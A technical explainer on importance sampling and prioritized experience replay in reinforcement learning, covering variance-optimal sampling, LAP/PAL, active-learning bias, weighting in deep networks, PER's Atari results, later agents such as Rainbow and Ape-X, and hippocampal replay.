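Once the weights are in place, all sampling rules give the same gradient on average and differ only in how noisy it is. Katharopoulos and Fleuret show why the noise matters. Let θ* be the best parameters, ḡ the average gradient and V the total variance of the estimate. One step with learning rate η reduces the squared distance to θ* by an average of

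2η·(θ − θ*)·ḡ − η²·‖ḡ‖² − η²·V

The sampling rule affects only V, so the best rule is the one with the lowest variance.

A single draw gives the estimate g_i/(N·P(i)). Its variance is its average squared length minus ‖ḡ‖², which is fixed. The best probabilities therefore minimize the average squared length:

(1/N²)·Σ ‖g_i‖²/P(i)

Moving a small amount of probability from example j to example i lowers the term for i at a rate of ‖g_i‖²/P(i)² and raises the term for j at a rate of ‖g_j‖²/P(j)². At the minimum, no such move lowers the total, so the ratio ‖g_i‖/P(i) must be the same for every example. The optimal probability of each example is therefore proportional to the length of its gradient.

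The table shows this for two examples with gradients 9 and 1, whose mean is 5.

| Sampling rule | Chance of drawing the 9 | Estimate from the 9 | Estimate from the 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| Proportional to gradient length | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The wrong way round | 0.1 | 45 | 0.56 | 178 |

Under the optimal rule, both draws give exactly the right answer. With a bad score, as in the last row, the estimate is still right on average but far noisier than under uniform sampling.

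The variance reaches zero only because the two gradients point the same way. If they were 9 and −1, the optimal rule would reduce the variance from 25 to 9. The same rule applies to real networks, whose gradients point in many directions. *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (2015) proves that this rule minimizes the variance summed over all parameters.

The gain also depends on how much the gradient norms differ between examples. At the start of training they are all about the same, so there is little to gain. Katharopoulos and Fleuret measured this while training a network on CIFAR-100. They repeatedly drew 128 images from a set of 1,024 and compared the estimated gradient with that of the full set. Sampling in proportion to their upper bound on the gradient norm reduced the noise almost as much as using the exact norm did. Sampling in proportion to the loss made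 the estimate noisier than uniform sampling did, especially early in training.

Importance weights also help explain why this method worked despite wrong labels, while selecting the examples with the highest gradient norm did not. It still samples mislabelled examples often, but the weights shrink each of their updates in proportion, so their total influence is the same as under uniform sampling.

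### Every sampling rule is also a loss function

*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) proves that unequal sampling with one loss has the same average gradient as uniform sampling with another. The change in the loss takes a simple form when the sampling probabilities depend on the model's own errors.

Take the squared error ½δ², where δ is the TD error. Its gradient with respect to the prediction has size |δ|. Sampling with priority |δ|^α multiplies an item's average contribution by |δ|^α, and importance weights with exponent β multiply it by |δ|^(−αβ). The result has size

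|δ|^(1 + α(1−β))

Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of the loss

|δ|^(2 + α(1−β))

The derivation treats the normalizing constant, which depends on the priorities of all the items, as fixed. With full correction (β = 1), the exponent is 2, so the loss is still the squared error. With α = 1 and no correction, the exponent is 3, so the agent in effect minimizes a cubic loss.

The exponent determines which summary statistic of the data the model learns. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its true value is 1.

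| Effective loss | Exponent | Value learnt |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 (the median) |
| Squared error | 2 | 1 (the mean) |
| Squared error, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 1.66 |
| Squared error, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

A short calculation confirms the last row. At an estimate of 2.5, the error is 2.5 for each of the nine zeros and 7.5 for the 10. Sampling in proportion to the error therefore draws the 10 a quarter of the time, so the sampled payoffs average 2.5, the same as the estimate. An agent that doesn't correct for this sampling overrates actions with rare large payoffs and underrates actions with rare large losses.

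A higher exponent also makes the model more sensitive to noise. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) fitted a small network to a wavy curve with random noise in the training targets. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the cubic and fourth-power losses learnt faster than the squared error. At 0.5, the cubic loss no longer had an advantage and the fourth-power loss was worse.

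Pan and colleagues also used the equivalence to explain why prioritized replay learns quickly at first. At a learning rate of 1, the time gradient descent takes to reduce an error from e₀ to e is ln(e₀/e) with the squared error and 1/e − 1/e₀ with the cubic loss. Reducing the error from 2 to 1 takes 0.69 with the squared error and 0.50 with the cubic loss. Reducing it from 2 to 0.1 takes 3.0 with the squared error and 9.5 with the cubic loss, because the cubic loss is very flat near its minimum.

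This explains less about sampling than it seems to, because all 1,000 errors in the numerical example start at 2, and prioritized sampling is identical to uniform sampling when all errors are equal. The cubic loss learns faster in this example only because its gradients are larger, and a higher learning rate would have the same effect. The normalising constant in prioritized sampling removes this advantage, so any gain from prioritized sampling must come from differences between the errors.

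### LAP and PAL

Conversely, sampling in proportion to |δ| and minimizing the absolute error gives the same average gradient direction as uniform sampling with the squared error, so the model learns the mean without importance weights. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, of all combinations of loss and sampling scheme with a given average gradient, the one that uses the absolute error has the lowest variance. Its steps are all the same size, as they were under the optimal rule in the example with gradients 9 and 1.

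Steps of constant size can overshoot when the error is small. Their method, Loss-Adjusted Prioritized (LAP) experience replay, therefore uses the Huber loss, which is the squared error for errors below 1 and grows in proportion to the error above that. The priority is

max(|δ|^α, 1)

All transitions with errors below 1 have the same priority, so prioritization does not distort their squared-error loss. For larger errors, the effective exponent of the loss is 1 + α, which is at most 2 when α is at most 1. The minimum priority also keeps transitions in use when their last recorded error was close to zero.

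The second method, Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL), samples uniformly and builds the same average gradient into the loss:

- ½δ²/λ if |δ| is at most 1
- |δ|^(1+α)/((1+α)·λ) if |δ| is larger

Here λ is the average LAP priority. The two methods have the same average gradient, so comparing them shows how much the sampling itself contributes.

Fujimoto and colleagues first added each method to TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, and trained robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The table gives final scores averaged over ten runs.

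| Task | TD3 | With PER | With LAP | With PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,571 | 13,928 | 14,837 | 15,012 |
| Hopper | 3,393 | 3,276 | 3,247 | 3,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,692 | 4,719 | 5,231 | 5,219 |
| Ant | 6,470 | 6,279 | 6,913 | 6,476 |
| Humanoid | 6,438 | 5,629 | 7,856 | 8,266 |

PER did not help TD3, which fits the theory, since TD3 uses the squared error and PER raises the exponent above 2. LAP and PAL both did much better on Humanoid, the hardest task, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between them on any task. On these tasks, changing the loss function could therefore replace prioritized sampling.

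The results were different on Atari, where LAP beat PER in nine of ten games, with a mean gain of 53% and a median of 25%, while PAL did worse than PER in six. Relative to the baseline, an improved version of DQN called Double DQN, the median gain was 24% for LAP and 7% for PAL. The mean gains were 148% and 20%, but a few games with very large gains raised the mean for LAP. The sampling itself seems to have helped here, perhaps because many Atari games give rewards rarely. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of sampling, because LAP samples by errors recorded at each transition's last replay, while PAL uses current errors.

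### Statistical bias in active learning

Active learning has the same problem in a different form. Because it favours unusual or difficult examples, the average loss on the labelled set is usually higher than on the whole pool. Most researchers ignore this bias. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) looked at 15 highly cited papers that used active learning with neural networks on images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither addressed it.

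Ordinary importance weights do not remove this bias, because an expert labels each example only once. The pool therefore shrinks after every pick, and the probabilities no longer refer to the whole pool. Farquhar and colleagues instead use each pick to estimate the average loss of the full pool. They count the examples labelled earlier at their known losses and use the new example, with an importance weight, to represent everything that was still unlabelled. They average these estimates to get their first unbiased estimator, R_PURE.

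R_PURE gives early picks too much weight. If the designer labels 10 examples from a pool of 100 at random, the first gets a weight of 1.09 and the last 0.91, although they should count equally. The second estimator, R_LURE, fixes this. Suppose the designer labels M examples from a pool of N. The weight of the m-th pick is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (u/q − 1)

where q is the probability with which the method chose that example and u is the probability under uniform sampling from those still unlabelled. If the first of the 10 picks was twice as likely as under uniform sampling, its weight is 1 + (90/99) × (0.5 − 1) = 0.55. Random labelling makes every weight 1, and so does labelling the whole pool.

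Both estimators need every unlabelled example to have some chance of selection. Choosing the example with the highest BALD score gives the others no chance, but a random draw that favours high scores can still select any of them.

Farquhar and colleagues first trained a linear regression on data that did not follow a straight line. Without correction, the unusual points pulled the line away from the best fit to the whole pool. With either set of weights, the line was close to that best fit after a few labels.

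They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters on a version of MNIST with unbalanced classes and noisy labels. The weights removed the bias from the loss estimate, and its variance was similar or lower. But networks trained with the weights had slightly higher test loss and lower accuracy than those trained without them. The correction didn't help in further tests either, including one on pictures of clothing and one with balanced classes.

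Their explanation is that overfitting creates a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible network's loss is lower on the training examples than on new data, while active learning picks hard examples, which raises the training loss. On MNIST the two biases were about the same size and partly cancelled out, so removing one left the other with nothing to offset it. The linear regression hardly overfitted, so little offset its selection bias. The measurements fit this explanation, but they are of the estimated loss and do not directly show that selection bias led to better parameters.

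The researchers recommend the correction for simple models and for estimating the loss of a trained model, because overfitting to the labelled examples is no longer an issue once training has finished.

### Why weights fade in large networks

When a large network can fit every training example, as it often can, weighting some examples more heavily than others may make little difference to the final model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They multiplied the loss on one class by weights ranging from 1/256 to 1. Early in training, networks with a higher relative weight on dogs classified more test images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, this effect had disappeared.

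The networks had also learnt similar boundaries. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starts, 78% gave the same label. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cats and dogs test and found that the effect of weighting had vanished by about epoch 230.

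A one-dimensional example shows the cause. Put one training example of each class at x = −1 and x = +1, and let the classifier be k·(x − b), where b is the boundary and k is the classifier's confidence. The standard classification loss behaves like e^(−m) for an example the model classifies correctly with a large margin m. If the example at +1 has weight w, the loss is

w·e^(−k(1−b)) + e^(−k(1+b))

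For a given k, the loss is lowest at b = −ln(w)/(2k). With w = 256 and k = 5, the boundary is at −0.55, well away from the heavily weighted example. But the model can always reduce the loss further by raising k. At k = 50 the boundary is at −0.055, and it continues to approach the midpoint as k grows. A weight of 256 amounts to a fixed shift of 5.5 in the margin, which matters less as the margins grow.

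*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin, and the weights affect only the speed. Convergence is extremely slow, with the error shrinking in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. If the classes overlap, however, the weights have a lasting effect.

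The same argument applies to sampling. An example with a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies, and extra copies do not move the widest-margin boundary. Fixed unequal probabilities should therefore change how fast a network learns separable data but not the boundary it finally learns. Leaving examples out can change that boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network predicted that class less often, and weighting the loss did not undo the effect.

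These results apply to training that continues long after the network has fitted the data. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. The effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, but BERT fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved some of the effect because it stops k from growing without limit, but dropout did not. The effect also persists when the data conflict. For the action that yields 10 one time in ten, no single prediction can match both outcomes, so the sampling rule keeps affecting the estimate however long training lasts.

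Even when the final model is the same, weighting the loss can help a network learn rare classes sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weighting, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With weighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

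Changing the loss function can also preserve the effect of the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the fading to the exponential shape of the standard loss, cross-entropy, and replaced it with one that falls like 1/m^a, where a is a positive constant. In the one-dimensional example with a = 1, the best boundary for w = 256 is at −0.88, whatever k is. On image datasets, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that the weights have a stronger effect when such a loss falls more slowly.

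Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights still work there but need to be larger than the usual ratio of class sizes. For two classes, let p be the rare class's share of the data and r the number of input features per training example. In their simplified model with squared error, the weight that equalizes the error rates of the two classes is

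(1−p)/p + ((1−p)/p − 1) · r/(2p − r)

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, its usual weight is 4. With one feature for every five examples, the formula gives a weight of 7. Once there are two features for every five examples, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

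## Prioritized experience replay: the algorithm and its Atari results

### Uniform replay in DQN

A reinforcement learning agent keeps adding transitions to its replay buffer, and its learning targets change with its estimates. The choice of which transitions to replay therefore matters throughout training.

DQN learns an action value Q(s, a), which predicts the return after taking action a in state s. The TD error of a stored transition is

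δ = r + γ·max Q′(next state, a′) − Q(state, a)

The maximum runs over all actions a′. Q′ is the target network, an older copy of the main network that stays fixed for thousands of steps so that the targets do not shift with every update. The maximum of noisy estimates tends to be too high. Double DQN reduces this error by using the main network to select the next action and the target network to compute its value.

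DQN replays each transition eight times on average, because it draws 32 transitions from its buffer of a million after every four steps in the game. A transition waits an average of about 125,000 steps for its first replay, whether it records a rare success or a routine failure. The average transition in a full buffer is half a million steps, or 125,000 network updates, old. Schaul and colleagues noticed that some transitions drop out of the buffer without ever being replayed.

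### Prioritized sweeping

Researchers in planning had already studied the order of updates. A planner has a model of its environment, so it can update the value of any state at any time without acting. Suppose a corridor has ten states and the planner has just found a reward at the far end. If it updates the states from first to last, each pass carries the reward back by one state, so the first state's value changes only on the tenth pass, after 100 updates. Updating from last to first carries the reward all the way back in one pass of ten updates.

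Prioritized sweeping, which Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published in 1993, finds such an order automatically. It ranks states by how much an update would change their value and always updates the top one. As *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* explains, a surprise at one state may change the value of the states that lead to it, so those states should be updated next. In the corridor, each update moves the preceding state to the top of the ranking.

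PER applies this idea to an agent without a model, which can't look up every predecessor of a state. It instead bases each stored transition's priority on that transition's own last TD error. Schaul and colleagues also describe a variant closer to prioritized sweeping, in which a transition with a large error raises the priority of the one just before it.

### The Blind Cliffwalk

Schaul and colleagues designed a small artificial environment, the Blind Cliffwalk, to find out how much a good replay order could help. The agent starts at the first of n states in a row and has two actions. The correct action moves it forward, and the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for the correct action in the last state. The correct action alternates from state to state, so the agent can't learn one rule for all of them.

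A random player reaches the reward with probability 2^−n. The researchers filled the replay buffer by running each of the 2^n possible action sequences once. This produces 2^(n+1) − 2 transitions (2,046 for n = 10), and only one contains the reward.

Uniform sampling needs 2,046 draws on average to find that transition. The buffer holds two copies of the correct step before it, so finding one of those takes another 1,023 draws. It holds four copies of the step before that, so finding one takes about 512. In total, the reward first affects the estimate for the starting state after about 4,090 draws. Replaying transitions in the best order takes ten draws. For n = 16, uniform sampling takes about 262,000 draws and the best order takes 16. Each extra state roughly doubles the number of draws for uniform sampling and adds one draw to the best order.

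Learning accurate values takes longer, because in these experiments each update corrected only a quarter of the error. The researchers counted the updates needed to bring the mean squared error below 0.001. They compared uniform sampling with an oracle that always replayed the transition whose update would reduce the total error most. The oracle's advantage grew exponentially with n. No real agent can use this oracle, because it needs the true values that the agent is trying to learn. But replaying the transition whose TD error was largest when last measured also took far fewer updates than uniform sampling.

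The test favours prioritization because every outcome is predictable, so a large error always means the agent has something to learn. The buffer also contains a success from the start, so the experiment measures how quickly an agent learns from a rare success, but not whether it can reach one.

### The algorithm step by step

Always replaying the largest error suits the Cliffwalk but is fragile elsewhere, so PER draws at random. With the Atari settings, the agent repeats this cycle:

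1. Take four steps in the game and store each new transition with the highest priority that any transition has had so far.
2. Draw 32 transitions from the buffer with probability P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α, where p_i is the priority of transition i.
3. Give each one the importance weight w_i = (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions, and divide all the weights by the largest.
4. Compute the current TD error of each transition and take a training step in which its contribution is multiplied by w_i.
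5. Record the new |δ| as the priority of those 32 transitions and leave all other priorities as they are.

The first step prevents the agent from overlooking new experience. A new transition has no recorded TD error yet, and if its default priority were low, it might leave the buffer without ever being replayed.

In the second step, α controls how strongly the priorities affect the draw. Setting it to 0 gives uniform sampling. Values between 0 and 1 favour large errors but stop a few transitions from dominating, which matters because a recorded error may be noisy or out of date.

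The third step corrects the bias from unequal sampling, but only partly until β reaches 1 at the end of training. Schaul and colleagues reasoned that a small bias does little harm early on, when the agent's behaviour and targets are changing anyway. Dividing by the largest weight ensures that the weights never enlarge an update. Otherwise, a rare draw of a low-priority transition could cause an extremely large step.

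The weights also help with large errors. A gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current parameters, so one large step on a transition with a large error can do damage. PER instead replays such a transition many times with a reduced weight and computes a new gradient each time.

The last step saves computation because the training step already computes the TD errors of the 32 replayed transitions. Refreshing every priority would take a million forward passes per update.

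### One sampling step with four transitions

Suppose the buffer holds four transitions whose last TD errors had sizes 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and that α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the values Schaul and colleagues used at the start of training.

| Last TD error (size) | Raised to the power 0.6 | Probability | Weight, β = 0.4 | Weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
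| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |

The powers add up to 3.43, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities. For the first transition, N·P is 4 × 0.44 = 1.77, and 1.77 to the power −0.4 is 0.80. The same calculation gives the last transition the largest weight, 1.63. Dividing the first weight by this maximum gives 0.80/1.63 = 0.49.

The first error is 20 times as large as the last, but its transition is only six times as likely to be drawn. The weights reduce the first transition's influence on the average update, which is its probability times its weight, to about three times that of the last transition. At the end of training, when β = 1, all four transitions have equal influence.

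Suppose PER samples the first transition, whose error is now 1.2 because the network has since learnt from other transitions. PER records the new error, and the transition's probability of being sampled falls from 0.44 to 0.37. The other three transitions keep their old priorities, even if their true errors have changed just as much.

### Proportional and rank-based priorities

The example uses the proportional variant, in which the priority is

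p = |δ| + ε

The small constant ε, which the table leaves out, gives a transition with zero error some chance of being replayed again. Without it, the agent would never replay that transition again, so its priority would stay at zero even if its error grew.

The rank-based variant sorts the buffer by |δ| and sets

p = 1/rank

With α = 0.7, the value Schaul and colleagues chose for this variant, the four probabilities are 0.41, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15. They depend only on the order of the errors. If a noise spike raised the largest error from 2 to 200, the rank-based probabilities would not change, but the proportional variant would draw that transition 93% of the time.

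The researchers expected the rank-based variant to be more robust, but the two variants performed similarly. They suspected this was because DQN already clips rewards and TD errors to the range from −1 to 1, which removes the outliers.

### The sum-tree

A simple implementation of the proportional variant would add up a million priorities for every draw. PER avoids this with a sum-tree, a binary tree whose leaves hold the priorities raised to the power α. Every other node holds the sum of the two nodes below it, so the top node holds the total.

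In the example, the leaves are 1.52, 1.00, 0.66 and 0.25. The two nodes above them hold 2.52 and 0.91, and the top holds 3.43. To draw a transition, the program picks a random number between 0 and 3.43, say 2.80. Because 2.80 exceeds the left-hand sum of 2.52, the program moves right and subtracts 2.52, which leaves 0.28. That is less than 0.66, so it selects the third transition.

A tree that stores a million transitions needs only about 20 levels. Sampling a transition follows one path down the tree, and changing a priority updates only the sums on one path up. To choose a batch of 32, the program divides the total priority into 32 equal ranges and draws one number from each, which spreads the batch over the whole buffer.

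The rank-based variant needs a sorted buffer, and keeping a million changing errors in exact order took most of the running time in early experiments. Schaul and colleagues instead used a roughly ordered structure and sorted it fully only once every million steps. Prioritization then added 2–4% to the running time, and the sum-tree took about as long. PER never scores candidates that it then rejects, as online batch selection on labelled data does, so even a modest gain in learning speed can save computation.

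### The Atari results

Schaul and colleagues added PER to DQN and to a tuned version of Double DQN, and trained each agent for 200 million frames per game. They scaled scores so that 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player. Each test game began from a position in a human player's game, so the agent could not rely on a memorized opening.

| | DQN | DQN, rank-based PER | Double DQN | Double DQN, rank-based PER | Double DQN, proportional PER |
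|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 49 | 49 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Median score | 48% | 106% | 111% | 113% | 128% |
| Mean score | 122% | 355% | 418% | 454% | 551% |
| Games better than without PER | – | 41 | – | 38 | 42 |
| Games above human level | 15 | 25 | 30 | 33 | 33 |

The largest gain came from the prioritized DQN, an early version of the method. It used no importance weights and instead lowered α from 0.5 to 0 during training, so it ended with uniform sampling.

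PER also made learning faster, by a factor of about two according to the researchers. The median score across the games reached the best level of ordinary Double DQN after 38% of the training time with the proportional variant and 47% with the rank-based variant. In games such as Battlezone, Zaxxon and Frostbite, the uniform agent's scores stayed low for a long time before rising, and PER shortened this delay.

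Schaul and colleagues warn against relying on the means, because one game, Video Pinball, dominates them. PER raised DQN's score on this game from −5% to 4,042%, which accounts for 83 of the 233 percentage points by which the mean increased. This is partly due to the scaling, which divides by the gap between human and random play. In Video Pinball, the random player scored higher than the human.

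The medians are uncertain too, because each score came from a single training run and results varied substantially in the games that the researchers repeated with eight random starts. The rank-based variant's two-point gain over Double DQN could easily be due to chance. The number of improved games is stronger evidence. If PER made no difference, it would win at least 42 of the 57 games in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

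The researchers also cut the prioritized agents' learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, because large TD errors produce large gradients. Part of the effect in the table could therefore come from the lower learning rate rather than from prioritization.

PER did not help in the games where rewards are hardest to find. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must take many correct actions before the first reward, every agent scored about 0%. Prioritization can help an agent learn more from a rare success, but only after the agent has achieved one.

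Schaul and colleagues also tried the method on labelled data. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and tested on all ten digits equally. Sampling in proportion to the last error, without importance weights, beat uniform sampling. It came close to the accuracy of a network trained with 100 times the weight on the rare digits, although it used no information about which digits were rare. The labels in this test were reliable, so a high loss usually pointed to something the network could learn.

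### Rainbow

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined PER with five other separately proposed improvements to DQN in one agent. With multi-step learning, the target includes the rewards of the next three steps instead of one. With distributional learning, the network predicts a probability for each possible return instead of only the average. The other three improvements were Double DQN's correction, a new network layout and a new way to explore. Rainbow reached a median of 153% over 57 games from human starting positions, compared with 128% for Double DQN with PER.

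The researchers removed one part at a time and retrained the agent to measure what each contributed. Removing PER or multi-step learning lowered the median score most, and the full agent beat each of these two reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning had the next largest effect. Removing Double DQN's correction or the new network layout made little difference to the median.

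This is better evidence for PER than the original comparison, because every version of Rainbow used the same reduced learning rate. However, it only shows what PER adds to this combination of components. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later work on smaller benchmarks found that the components can interact differently.

Rainbow also changed the priority. Its network predicts a distribution, so Hessel and colleagues replaced the TD error with the loss that the agent minimizes, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target and predicted distributions. They suggest that this may cope better with randomness, because the loss can keep falling when returns are random. But it doesn't fall to zero. In the earlier example of a game that ends with a reward of 0 or 2, even a perfect prediction leaves a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) after either outcome.

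### Ape-X

Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, scaled the method up with an agent, Ape-X. In their main Atari experiment, 360 copies of the agent, known as actors, played the game in parallel and sent their transitions to one shared buffer. A single learner trained the network on prioritized samples from that buffer and regularly sent the actors its latest parameters. When one actor found a valuable transition, that transition got a high priority and soon affected all the actors.

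The actors produced about 12,500 transitions per second, and the learner processed about 9,700. The average transition was therefore replayed about 0.8 times, compared with 8 in DQN. Many transitions were never replayed, so the learner depended on the priorities to find the useful ones.

Giving new transitions the highest priority no longer works at this scale, because the learner would spend all its time on the newest data and still fall behind. Ape-X's actors instead calculate a TD error for each transition before sending it, which takes no extra computation because they already evaluate the network to choose actions.

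Ape-X reached a median score of 358% from human starting positions, more than twice Rainbow's, and trained for five days to Rainbow's ten. But it used 22.8 billion frames per game, 114 times as many as Rainbow, so its score is a poor measure of how efficiently it used its experience. Performance rose steadily as Horgan and colleagues increased the number of actors from 8 to 256, although the learner made the same number of updates.

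They also checked whether having many actors helped only by keeping the buffer fresh. They ran 32 actors and stored every transition eight times, so that the buffer turned over as fast as with 256 actors. Performance was worse than with 256, so the greater variety of experience must have mattered. In a version of Ape-X for simulated robots, the researchers also used the priorities to choose which transitions to delete, removing low-priority ones more often.

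### R2D2

In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the Ape-X design a network with memory, which can use information from earlier frames. They report that the agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 Atari games. A network with memory has to train on sequences, so R2D2 stores overlapping stretches of play instead of single transitions. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019), whose settings follow the original, uses sequences of 80 steps, a priority exponent of 0.9 and an importance-weight exponent of 0.6.

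Each sequence needs one priority. *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the formula as

p = 0.9 · (largest |δ|) + 0.1 · (mean |δ|)

Suppose one step in a sequence of 80 has an error of 2 and the rest have none. The mean error is only 0.025, so a priority based on the mean would be low despite the one large error. The formula gives a priority of 1.80. The agent still has to replay the whole sequence, including the 79 steps from which it learns nothing.

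### PER in recent agents

Strong Atari agents still use PER, usually in a milder form. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six newer techniques to Rainbow to create BTR, an agent that trains on a desktop computer in under 12 hours. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of its scores, was 7.4 times human level over 60 games, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow. Two agents that need much more computation, MEME and DreamerV3, reached 9.6.

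BTR uses α = 0.2. In the example with four transitions, this lowers the probability of sampling the transition with the largest error from 0.44 to 0.31 and raises the probability for the smallest error from 0.07 to 0.17, so sampling is much closer to uniform. Clark and colleagues tested BTR without PER on one game, Battlezone, and found that PER helped. They tested the newer components on five games, where a better network architecture gave the largest gain.

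Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, address the games where rewards are hard to find. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room and climbing down a ladder, and chooses between these skills and single actions. The network that makes this choice learns from prioritized replay with importance weights, while the network that learns the skills samples uniformly from the same buffer. One likely reason is that each skill has its own reward, so an error in predicting the game score is a poor guide to what the second network still has to learn.

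On ten especially difficult Atari games, Wayfarer beat Rainbow and matched DreamerV3. Lintunen and Machado tested what the skills contributed, but did not test the agent without PER. PER's continued use in these agents therefore shows that it works with newer methods, but is weaker evidence that they still need it. Researchers have also begun to use PER's formulas outside games. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to language models.

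### Replay in the brain

Animals appear to replay experience selectively too. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains cells that each fire when a rat is in a particular place. While the rat rests or sleeps, these cells often fire again in sequence, as if the rat were retracing a path. Schaul and colleagues cite evidence that rodents more often replay sequences associated with rewards, and possibly experiences with large TD errors.

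Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a theory in 2018 of which memories are worth replaying. As *Exploring replay* explains, they combined prioritized sweeping with Dyna, a method in which an agent learns from remembered or simulated steps between real ones. In their theory, the value of replaying a memory is

gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect on each visit to a state because the replay changes what it does there. Need is the number of times it can expect to visit that state, with earlier visits counting more.

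This differs from PER because an error has value only if correcting it changes a decision. Suppose an animal values the left path at 1 and the right path at 0, so it always goes left. Three discoveries would each produce an error of size 2:

| Discovery | Change in behaviour | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Left is worth 3 | None | 0 |
| Right is worth 2 | Switch to right | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Left is worth −1 | Switch to right | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

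PER would give all three the same priority. In the theory, the first has no value, and the value of the other two depends on how soon and how often the animal will return to the fork.

The theory also explains the direction of replay. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the steps that led to it, so replay should run backwards from the reward, as in prioritized sweeping. Before the animal sets off, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay should run forwards. Recordings from rats on a straight track show mostly forward sequences before a run and mostly backward ones after it.

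Gain is hard to calculate because the animal would have to know the effect of each replay before performing it. *Exploring replay* and related work treat the formula as a standard for what an ideal learner would do. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* instead proposes a model that selects memories based on how often the animal had certain experiences and how its surroundings are laid out. Early in learning, this model often produces the same sequences as the gain-based theory, and it performs nearly as well on navigation tasks.

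Planning may not be the only purpose of replay. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied people choosing between paths. Before a choice, replay of the possible paths was stronger when planning was more useful, as the theory predicts. After people saw the result, however, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less often. The researchers interpret this as a way to preserve memories that might otherwise fade. PER has no equivalent, because it raises a transition's priority only when replaying it reveals a larger error, no matter how long it has gone without being replayed.

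## Where prioritized replay fails: noise, stale priorities and neural networks

### Noisy rewards

Random outcomes mislead PER because they keep TD errors large after the agent has learnt the correct average. The average squared error has two parts:

average of δ² = (error in the predicted mean)² + variance of the noise

Training removes the first part and leaves the second.

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, showed the effect on a toy problem with five slot machines. Each machine pays 2 on average, but the standard deviation of the payout rises from 0.1 on the first to 2.1 on the last. The buffer holds one transition per machine, and each replay draws a new payout. Even for an agent that knows all five means exactly, the average absolute TD error is about 0.08 on the steadiest machine and 1.68 on the noisiest. Sampling in proportion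 to these averages would pick the noisiest machine 38% of the time and the steadiest 2%. In the experiment, PER over-sampled the noisy machines and ended with less accurate estimates than methods that favoured machines the agent knew less about.

Their remedy, UPER, keeps PER's sampling rule but changes the priority to

p = ½ · ln(1 + E/A)

Here A is the aleatoric uncertainty, estimated from the spread of the agent's predicted returns. E is the epistemic uncertainty, estimated as the squared TD error plus the disagreement within an ensemble of predictors. The formula measures information gain. If an unknown mean has variance E and one observation of it has noise variance A, the observation lowers the entropy of the mean by exactly this amount. With E = 1, a transition has priority 0.80 if A = 0.25 and 0.11 if A = 4.

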